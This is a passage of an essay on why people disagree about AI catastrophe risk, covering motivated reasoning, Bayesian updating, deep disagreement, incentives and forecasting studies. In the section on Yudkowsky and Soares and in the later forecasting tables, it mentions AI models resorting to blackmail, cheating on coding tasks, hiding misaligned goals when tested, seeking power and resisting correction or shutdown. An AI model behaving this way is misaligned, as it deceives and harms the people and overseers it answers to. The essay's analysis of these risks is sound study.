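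Honest reasoning is even harder to tell from stubbornness when the prior is more extreme. Suppose Cora, who puts the risk from AI at 0.1%, shares Gita's view of studies in general and reads one that concludes the risk is real. She should think this study has only about a 0.2% chance of being reliable, and her credence in the risk should rise to 0.3%. An observer would see her dismiss the study almost completely. Someone who was 99.9% sure of disaster would treat a reassuring study the same way.

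### Tests that can separate them

Researchers could distinguish the effects of what people want from the effects of what they already believe if they could change one without the other. One way to do this is to vary the order in which people learn things. A rational person's final credence doesn't depend on that order, because likelihood ratios multiply to the same product in any order. A wish, however, can only distort information that a person reads after forming the wish.

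*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports two experiments on real American ballot propositions. In the first, participants were told that one party's supporters endorsed a proposition. The experiment randomly varied which party this was, and whether participants learned of the endorsement before or after reading a reason for or against the proposition. Participants showed the usual signs of bias. They found reasons more persuasive when these fitted their earlier opinion, and an endorsement from their own party affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour. But the order made no difference, so these signs were not good evidence of motivated reasoning. People may sincerely think their own party supports better policies, in which case its endorsement is useful information.

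In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly told participants to argue for or against a proposition, without mentioning parties. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. They had the same information but seem to have read it as advocates. An unplanned analysis suggested that about half of the effect of learning their side first came from bias in how people's views shifted as each piece of information arrived.

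Michael Thaler's design, which Little and Nunnari describe in their review of earlier work, removes Gita's excuse. He asks people for their median estimate of a quantity, the number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. He then shows them a message, from a source that may or may not be truthful, saying either that the real figure is higher or that it is lower. Since they considered both equally likely, what the message says gives them no reason to trust it more or less. Yet people tend to trust the message more when it moves them towards what they would like to believe.

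Motivated reasoning is real, but it seems to depend on the situation more than people usually assume. *Persuasion in Parallel* and Little and Nunnari's first experiment suggest that ordinary people update reasonably well when they are only evaluating a policy. Another set of experiments, *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, suggests that conflict may make people update less. Little and Nunnari found few differences between kinds of people, and speculate that the most biased may be activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing. That group would include many of the best-known people on both sides of the AI debate.

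It also suggests a possible flaw in the adversarial collaboration, whose participants may have felt they were there to represent a side. But they had to summarise their opponents' views and look for cruxes, which is different from preparing a speech. The conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' study also changed their minds just as much when the researchers called the exchange a debate. And the order effect in Little and Nunnari's experiment was only about five percentage points. A single session can't show what years of public argument do to someone, but an effect of that size would explain very little of a gap between 0.12% and 20%.

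Researchers could run similar tests on AI risk. For example, they could describe a safety test to worried and unworried people and ask how informative it would be, before revealing how the AI model behaved. The answers would give each person's likelihood ratio, and hence how far they should update. If worried people then updated less than their own answers required after a reassuring result, but fully after an alarming one, their prior could not easily explain the difference. The same goes for unworried people with the results reversed.

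### Do scientists wait for their opponents to die?

The physicist Max Planck thought that even among scientists, a new truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared their subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

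After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They dealt with mainstream questions in the subfield but drew on ideas from outside it, and mostly came from newcomers rather than the star's established rivals.

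The study measures who publishes, not what anyone believes, so it can't show that the stars had refused to change their minds, and it supports Planck less than it seems to. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars kept others out through their influence over grants and journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars, perhaps because they were intimidated or because they sensibly expected the star to do the work better. Collaborators may have published less simply because they had lost a colleague.

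The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young and was small for those who died at an advanced age. This fits poorly with the idea of an old scientist clinging to old theories. Azoulay and colleagues add that earlier studies gave little support to the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained from the deaths, because the newcomers did not publish more in total and would presumably have written papers in other subfields instead.

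The study does show that a few prominent people can affect which ideas a field pursues, even without persuading or silencing anyone. Something similar could happen in the argument about AI. If young researchers hesitate to contradict the leading figures in AI safety, or its leading critics, each camp will seem more united than it is. But the study covered the life sciences, a large and settled area of research, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply elsewhere.

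### Who benefits from being worried or unworried?

Many people in the AI industry have a financial reason not to worry. An employee with shares in an AI company stands to lose money if fear of the technology leads to a pause. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, notes that AI companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public, and that American politicians have used recent warnings from lab researchers to call for hearings and pauses. It concludes that the warnings can't be marketing, since they threaten the companies' income. This is a good argument against the theory that the companies are behind all the warnings, but a weaker one against the theory that some companies like to describe their products as alarmingly powerful, because advertising can harm a company in ways it didn't foresee.

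Worried people have incentives too. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. More ordinary careers also depend on the problem being serious. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety, with grants from people who consider it urgent, would have a lot to lose by concluding that the danger was negligible. A funder that has given away large sums on the same basis would find that conclusion embarrassing.

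Reputation can keep people on both sides from changing their minds. A professor who has mocked talk of extinction for years would have to admit a public mistake, and so would a blogger who has predicted doom. Friends also matter, because some circles see taking the risk seriously as a sign of being thoughtful, while others see it as a sign of having read too much science fiction. Incentives can conflict too, so it isn't safe to guess a person's motives from their employer. Someone at an AI company who comes to think its work is dangerous may have to choose between their shares and the good opinion of worried friends.

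These motives don't show which view is correct. A salesman who tells you that your house has no smoke alarms wants your money, but you can check his claim by looking at the ceiling. Both sides of the AI debate have motives, so if a motive were enough to refute a belief, both would be wrong about whether the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, which is impossible because one of them must be right.

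A motive reduces how much you should learn from the bare fact that someone holds a view. Suppose a campaigner would call AI dangerous 90% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it weren't. The campaigner's warning then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. An AI executive's claim that AI is safe is similarly weak evidence if the executive would make it almost regardless. But if either of them points to an experiment, its value depends on how well the experimenters ran it, and a listener can check that without deciding whether the speaker is sincere.

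Motives can still affect which experiments a listener hears about. A campaign group may describe every alarming test and leave out the reassuring ones, and a company may do the opposite. The overall impression could then be wrong even if each item is accurate. The remedy is to look for what the speaker had a reason to leave out.

People deserve extra attention when they say something against their own interests. If a safety researcher announces that the danger is smaller than they used to think, or an AI company's engineer says it is larger, money is less likely to be their motive. This doesn't prove they are honest, because the researcher may enjoy being a contrarian and the engineer may be promoting a book.

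### When your peers change their minds

In Rosenberg and colleagues' study of AI risk, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants expected to change their own forecasts considerably if they learned that people like them had become more or less worried by 2030. This is a surprising thing to admit, but it is a prediction about themselves, so it doesn't show that they actually follow their peers.

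Changing your mind because people you trust have changed theirs may be reasonable. They have probably learned something important, just as umbrellas in the street are evidence of rain. A group's views could also change together without anyone influencing anyone else, for example after a dramatic event in 2028. But people may instead conform to the views of their friends and colleagues because it is unpleasant to be the only one who disagrees, and then find reasons that seem convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues think learning is a more likely explanation than conformity, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

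One difference between learning from peers and conforming to them is that their opinions should lose most of their weight once you know their reasons. Suppose a worried researcher hears that her colleagues have become less worried because of a new test result. Their change of mind is good evidence until she has studied the test carefully. After that, it adds little except a check on whether she has understood the test. If their opinion still sways her as strongly as before, she is more likely to be conforming. Another sign of conformity would be that equally well-informed people outside her circle have almost no effect on her.

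Even someone who wants only information can go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose Dan, who gives the risk a 25% chance of being real, sees ten colleagues become less worried. He considers each change of mind half as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. If all ten reached their conclusions independently, his credence should fall to about 0.03%, but if nine of them were following the first, it should fall only to about 14%. If Cora, who starts at 0.1%, saw ten colleagues become more worried and considered each change twice as likely if the risk is real, her credence should rise to about 51% if they were independent, but only to 0.2% if nine were following the first.

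## What if the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence?

Even two people with no stake in the answer can fail to reach agreement if they disagree about how to settle the question. Fogelin claimed in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument cannot resolve some disputes of this kind, however honest and careful the people are.

If two baseball fans disagree about which player hit more triples last year, they can look it up. The record book might contain a mistake, and one of them might prove it. But if one asked why anybody should trust record books at all, the other would hardly know how to answer. Fogelin calls an argument normal when the people arguing share many beliefs and preferences and agree on how to resolve their disagreements.

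He took this idea from *On Certainty*, a collection of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on knowledge and doubt. Wittgenstein says our questions and doubts depend on propositions we exempt from doubt, which he compares to the hinges a door turns on. He imagines meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could give them reasons to prefer physics, but eventually we would be relying on standards they don't share, and Wittgenstein writes that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion."

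Fogelin calls a clash between background commitments like these a deep disagreement. One of his examples is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because many of the people who benefit never suffered from prejudice, and many of those put at a disadvantage never gained from it. Supporters reply that the prejudice was against a group, so the group has a claim to redress. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims, and Fogelin sees no way to settle that.

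He also points out that calling someone pig-headed means accusing them of clinging to a view despite reasons they would give weight to in a matter they cared less about. If two people share no such reasons, neither can fairly call the other pig-headed.

### Is there any way out of a deep disagreement?

Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally by suspending judgment, an answer Henderson (2020) examines. If neither side can show that its principles are better, both can stop being confident, which is a reasonable outcome even though nobody has won.

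Suspending judgment is harder when the question is how probable something is. If Cora and Dan both suspended judgment, they might each say the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 0.1% and 25%. That would be a large concession from Cora, because most of that range is high enough to worry her.

Wright and a co-author distinguish two claims that Fogelin treats as one: that argument can't settle some disputes, and that nothing rational can settle them. The first could be true without the second. For example, someone who trusts an oracle might move to a town full of physicists, notice that their predictions keep coming true, and change their mind without hearing an argument. People who disagree about a method can also look for a test both sides accept, such as asking the oracle and a physicist for the date of the next eclipse.

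Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, raises the practical problem that people may not be able to tell whether their disagreement is deep. A long argument can look the same whether it is about to succeed or never will. Fogelin doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common, so it would be a mistake to assume that a disagreement about AI is deep just because it has gone on for years.

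### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for their participants' disagreement. The last was that the two groups had different worldviews that affected much more than their opinions about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that people would keep surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

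One participant distinguishes "default-success" reasoners, who ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, from "default-failure" reasoners, who ask what would have to go right for it to survive.

The groups also differed over how much a theoretical result could tell them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, there was a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work in principle. The median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%. The skeptics' forecasts wouldn't change. However, a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution qualified, so the skeptics may have doubted the panel as much as the theory.

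Neither group seemed to put much trust in the other's experts, either. The researchers scored how informative each question was as a percentage of how informative it would be to know whether the catastrophe happens. News that superforecasters had become worried scored 1.15% with the skeptics and 0.43% with the concerned group. News that well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates scored 2.43% with the concerned group and zero with the median skeptic.

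People outside forecasting studies also disagree about whom to believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. An article in Prospect, a British magazine, complained that journalists had assumed the people who build AI must know best. It argued that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's call for many different kinds of expertise. A reader who accepts this won't be persuaded by learning that more AI researchers have become afraid.

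The evidence for the worldview explanation is weaker than for the others. It comes mostly from what participants happened to write, and Rosenberg and colleagues say a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of their project. They would like to know whether the same people would divide in the same way over other subjects. If the skeptics accepted long theoretical arguments about, say, economics, their distrust of such arguments about AI might result from their doubts rather than cause them.

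### How much should anyone trust a long argument?

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the number of steps in the argument. Suppose a catastrophe requires five independent things to happen, each with an 80% chance. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone who finds every step convincing should still think the conclusion is probably false.

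But the answer changes a lot if the steps are related, or if there are other ways to reach the same outcome.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 80% each | 33% |
| The first step at 80%, and each later step at 95% if the earlier ones happen | 65% |
| Five steps at 80% that all happen or all fail together | 80% |
| Three independent routes, each with five independent steps at 80% | 70% |

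The steps in an argument about AI are probably related. For instance, if developers fail to notice that a system has bad goals, they are less likely to stop it in time. Carlsmith's method of estimating each premise assuming the earlier ones are true allows for this, but only if people actually raise their later estimates. Different routes to catastrophe are also unlikely to be independent, since most need very capable AI, so the 70% in the last row is too high for most realistic cases.

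Someone who treats failure as the default can use the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, then humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. The two calculations can't both be correct, because the chances of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%, and these add up to about 66%. At least one calculation leaves out some of the ways its outcome could happen. So multiplying the probabilities of steps is a reasonable check on an argument, but it can't show which outcome should be the default.

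Uncertainty about the steps causes another problem. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates reaches a many-step estimate of about 1.6%, but warns that averages are misleading when the estimates for each step could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 99%. The average chance of catastrophe is 25%, but in three of the four possible combinations the chance is below 1%, and in the fourth it is 98%. Someone who said "we are probably safe" and someone who said "the risk is 25%" could both be right. The average is the better guide to how much to spend on precautions, because it includes the one bad case.

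Skeptics also have a simpler reason for distrust. One of the concerned participants, asked for the other side's best arguments, wrote that long lines of reasoning built on vague concepts such as "intelligence", with no direct evidence for them, have often turned out wrong. This is a good reason to be less sure of the conclusion, but not to put its chance near zero, because a kind of reasoning that is often wrong can still have a fair chance of being right. The skeptics' expectation that the world will change slowly also depends on a theory, namely that the future of AI will resemble the past of other technologies.

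### Could anything count against the case for catastrophe?

Some critics make the more serious charge that no observation could disprove the case for catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone. The three critics have a stake in the matter, because they were replying to people who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world.

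Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anybody's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

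They have a point, because Yudkowsky and Soares do count bad behaviour as support for their theory, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. But if bad behaviour is evidence for alien goals, good behaviour has to be evidence against them, though it can be much weaker. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of catching a model in blackmail if its goals are alien, and a 2% chance if they aren't. Catching it would multiply the odds of alien goals by 5, while a clean result would multiply them by about 0.92. After 20 independent clean results, the odds would be less than a fifth of what they were.

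The same objection applies to Barnett and colleagues. They don't count the blackmail and cheating as evidence of alien goals, because people do these things too. But a system trained on human writing will probably seem human in most of what it does, whatever its goals. And when Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some hostile prompts make AI systems behave strangely, Barnett and colleagues reply that this reveals little about how future systems will behave in ordinary use. It is hard to see what evidence of alien goals they would accept from present systems.

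The case for safety also depends on whether methods that work on weak AI systems will work on stronger ones, which nobody can test yet. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only while a system is too weak to resist correction, and that every fix must be in place before it can resist. Success with weak systems fits both views, so it provides little evidence for one over the other.

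The two sides could make more progress on whether there will be a long stage when AI systems are hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. Barnett and colleagues compare AI systems at this stage to Microsoft. If the stage lasts years, people will have time to find mistakes and correct them.

A claim that can't be tested today may still be true, but it is hard to justify being very confident in it. This is as big a problem for someone who is 99.9% sure that everyone will be fine as it is for a book that says everyone will die. It is a smaller problem for someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 5%.

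### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has serious risks, but object to putting probabilities on extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do with drivers, but human extinction from AI resembles nothing on record. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a guess that looks like a measurement.

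They also argue that a good track record doesn't help us judge forecasts of very rare events. A forecaster could be perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to expose her under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So if a successful forecaster says the chance of extinction is 1%, we can't tell from her record whether she should have said one in a million.

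Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such numbers, but not to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models takes something from the people who would have used them, so it owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. A forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10% isn't such an explanation.

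In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single P(doom) number with separate measures of randomness and ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that you will roll a star, Lohn's term for the strength of the evidence for it, is 17%. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility, meaning whatever the evidence against it leaves open, is 67%. If you assume the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones, the probability is 33%.

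Lohn applies this to the 250-fold gap between the two groups at the start of Rosenberg and colleagues' study. He splits each group's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. He then calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
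| Evidence against it | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plausibility | about 50% | about 99.9% |

In this illustration, the two groups agree completely on the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think the groups believed this, since the concerned participants clearly thought they had evidence for their view. But nobody asked them how strong the evidence was on each side, and he recommends that policymakers always ask.

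Those are good questions, but the arithmetic has problems. Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would put the skeptics at 25% and the concerned group at 50%, which would remove most of the gap. Combining experts can also give very different results. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming.

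A common reply to such proposals is that people who have to act can't avoid probabilities. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends their use in policy against criticism from Narayanan and Kapoor, and discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The rule is worth the money if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.02%. A government that accepts the other figures and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance is lower, even if it never writes down a number.

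The government can still decide without a precise forecast. Cora, who puts the chance at 0.1%, and Dan, who puts it at 25%, should both support the rule. They would disagree about a rule that cost $1 trillion, because it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts therefore matter most for expensive policies. But as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on their essay, uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is safer.

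### What two opposed worldviews agreed on

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", in which they predict that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. The same month, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. That July, one author from each side and Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who brought the two groups together, spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none.

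The joint essay that followed, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

| Subject | What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How well the scores predict performance in real jobs |
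| Strong AGI | If it arrived within ten years, it would not be a normal technology | Whether it will (the *AI 2027* authors' median dates ran from 2030 to 2035) |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman systems |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would lead to rapid progress |

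They also agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should check the most advanced models. Both camps can support these policies without settling who is right about 2040.

Some of the agreement comes from definitions. If strong AGI means something that outdoes people at nearly everything, both sides can easily accept that its arrival would be abnormal. The agreement still helps, because it moves the argument from whether AI is "normal" to whether strong AGI is coming soon. But if both sides expect much the same from the next few years, what happens in those years will be weak evidence about which side is right.

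Narayanan and Kapoor had explained earlier that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, why the two camps talk past each other. They describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and tools for gaining knowledge that reinforce one another. The *AI 2027* team kept asking them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045 and saw their refusal as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such detailed scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. Their critic Scott Alexander considers self-improving AI a crux, but they barely discuss it because they think the main obstacles are outside the AI system.

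This sounds a lot like Fogelin's account of deep disagreement, in which each principle belongs to a system of beliefs and habits. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor report that moderated conversations with the other side have gone well, and the two groups have been working together on measurements that could show which predicted future is coming true.

### Is the disagreement deep or only stubborn?

Facts could change most of the dispute about AI risk, so most of it is not deep by Fogelin's test. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves. According to a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, both groups named results that would change their forecasts.

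The two sides don't rely on incompatible methods either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that everyone accepted theoretical arguments and comparisons with the past can both fail. The concerned participants knew that people had often predicted upheavals that never came, and the skeptics knew that large changes sometimes come quickly. They disagreed about how much weight to give each method, whereas Wittgenstein's oracle-followers gave physics none.

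It isn't fair to call most people on either side stubborn, because neither side has yet seen evidence that its own standards would require it to find compelling. Both would trust the same evidence, but they are arguing about an outcome that may not be known for decades.

Some parts of the dispute are hard to resolve with evidence. Someone who thinks the idea of superintelligence is incoherent won't care how fast AI is approaching it, and someone who sees every friendly act by an AI as a possible disguise will learn little from a test. The argument over whether AI builders are the right experts to ask is partly about power, which better forecasts won't settle.

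Even the question of whether to trust long theoretical arguments may have a neutral test. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust such arguments make more accurate forecasts. Both sides already care about forecasting records, so neither would have to give up its worldview to accept the result as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, with some justification, that accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about extinction.

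## What would count as a reason to change your mind?

An observation is a reason to become more confident in a claim only if you would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. This test, an informal version of the likelihood ratio, rules out many observations that sound relevant.

One question in Rosenberg and colleagues' study of AI risk was whether, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models in different fields adopting goals, such as self-preservation, that help with almost any other goal. The case for worry relies heavily on this tendency, yet the answer would not have changed the median participant's view in either the worried or the skeptical group. One worried participant thought the behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate", and a skeptic who had already reviewed one such paper expected more to follow. If researchers would publish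 these papers whether or not the world was heading for catastrophe, the papers are very weak evidence of whether it is.

The median participants were equally unmoved by two questions that people argue about a great deal: whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### Why expected updates have to balance

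Call the claim H and a possible observation E. H can be true with E or without it, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that to each term gives

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where the vertical bar means "given". Your present credence is therefore an average of the credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. The usual name for this is conservation of expected evidence.

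An average has to lie between the numbers that go into it. So if E would raise your credence, its absence must lower it. The sizes have to balance too:

P(E) × (rise if E happens) = P(not E) × (fall if E doesn't happen)

Suppose Dan puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. He thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system will cause a major disaster next year, and that such a disaster would raise his estimate to 50%. His expected rise is 10% of 25 points, or 2.5 points. To balance it, a year without a disaster has to lower his estimate to about 22%, even though he expected such a year.

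The same goes for Cora, at 0.1%. If she would treat the failure of a heavily promoted AI product as a sign that the technology is overrated, she should become a little more worried when a product works as promised.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their current forecast, the chance of each event and their forecast if it happened, then used this equation to calculate their forecast if it didn't. The equation can also expose mistakes. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, gives an event a 50% chance and says it would raise their estimate to 5% would have to put the risk at minus 3% if it didn't happen. The researchers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

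### When every result seems to confirm the theory

Some worried people think that an AI model that lies has bad goals, and that a model that behaves well is hiding them. Either thought could be right in a particular case, but suppose lying and behaving well were the only possible results of a test, and both would make Dan more worried. His average future credence would then be higher than his present one, which would violate the equation, so he should have been more worried before the test.

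There is a consistent version of the suspicion. Dan can treat perfect behaviour as a bad sign, provided that some other result would reassure him. Suppose he expects the following from a safety test:

| Result | Chance if the risk is real | Chance if it isn't | Dan's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its testers and they notice | 10% | 2% | about 63% |
| The model makes ordinary mistakes | 50% | 78% | about 18% |
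| The model behaves flawlessly | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Dan becomes more worried if the model lies, but also if it behaves flawlessly, perhaps because he thinks a flawless model has worked out that it is being tested. To balance this, ordinary mistakes, which he expects to see 71% of the time, must make him less worried. Anyone who finds both lies and good behaviour worrying should be able to say what result would reassure them.

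Skeptics can fall into the same trap. If operators stop an AI system that is doing something dangerous, a skeptic may say that safeguards work, and if no system does anything dangerous, that there was never a problem. Only a disaster that nobody stops would then count against the skeptic's view. This can be consistent too, but only if the skeptic was already almost certain of seeing favorable evidence, so each piece of it should barely change their view.

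It's easy to break this rule without noticing, because once people see a result, they can nearly always find a reason why it was what they expected. The best protection is to write down beforehand how you would respond to each possible result.

### How much is an answer worth?

A question is informative if its answer has a reasonable chance of changing your credence by a reasonable amount, so some answers that would change your credence aren't worth waiting for. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative questions were as "value of information".

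It is based on the log score, a way of grading forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose your credence moves from *q* to *p* when you learn something. If *p* is right, the improvement you should expect in your score is

gain = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers to a crux question, C:

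value of information = P(C) × (gain if C happens) + P(not C) × (gain if it doesn't)

The researchers chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They illustrate the measure with a concerned participant at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of coming true. The last three rows are calculated from the formula using base-10 logarithms.

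| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence if the crux comes true | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Value of knowing whether the catastrophe happens | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| First value as a share of the second | about 5% | about 9.5% |

In both columns, the participant's current estimate equals the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, as conservation of expected evidence requires. For the concerned participant, 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25. Her crux would be good news but probably won't happen, so she will most likely end up slightly more worried. The skeptic's crux would be bad news and is also unlikely, so the skeptic will most likely end up less worried.

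The skeptic's question is less informative in absolute terms because someone who is 99% sure has little left to learn, but it is more informative as a share of what each person could learn. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match how informative the best question was for the median participant in each group. So for a typical participant, the answer to the best available question about the years to 2030 would be 5% to 10% as informative as knowing the eventual outcome.

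The skeptics said that two deadly AI incidents, the second larger than the first, would worry them a lot. But they thought these incidents so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether they happened, so the incidents had a low value of information.

### What would move each side

The two groups' most informative questions were almost entirely different. These are the median answers to some of them. The starting forecasts were 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the skeptics. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to balance.

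| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
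| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system of their own after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so they wanted to know whether the means to do it would exist. The median concerned participant didn't care about this, presumably because they already assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way. Explaining why alignment is difficult may therefore not address a skeptic's doubts.

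The link between an event and the risk can be indirect. If researchers produced a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, while staying good at other tasks, the concerned group's median would fall to 8% and the skeptics' median wouldn't change. Several participants cared about this because the question also required solid theoretical reasons for thinking the model would never fail, and having those reasons would mean that people understood AI models much better than they do now.

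These forecasts are about what an event would reveal, which can differ from what it would cause. A new law might make AI safer and still be a reason to worry more, because governments may have passed it in response to something alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way, so their answers shouldn't be read as opinions on which policies would help.

Each group had only 11 people, so much of the ranking is also noise. When the researchers redrew the groups at random from the same participants, a few of the top questions stayed near the top, but many of the others were indistinguishable.

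### Questions that bring people together or drive them apart

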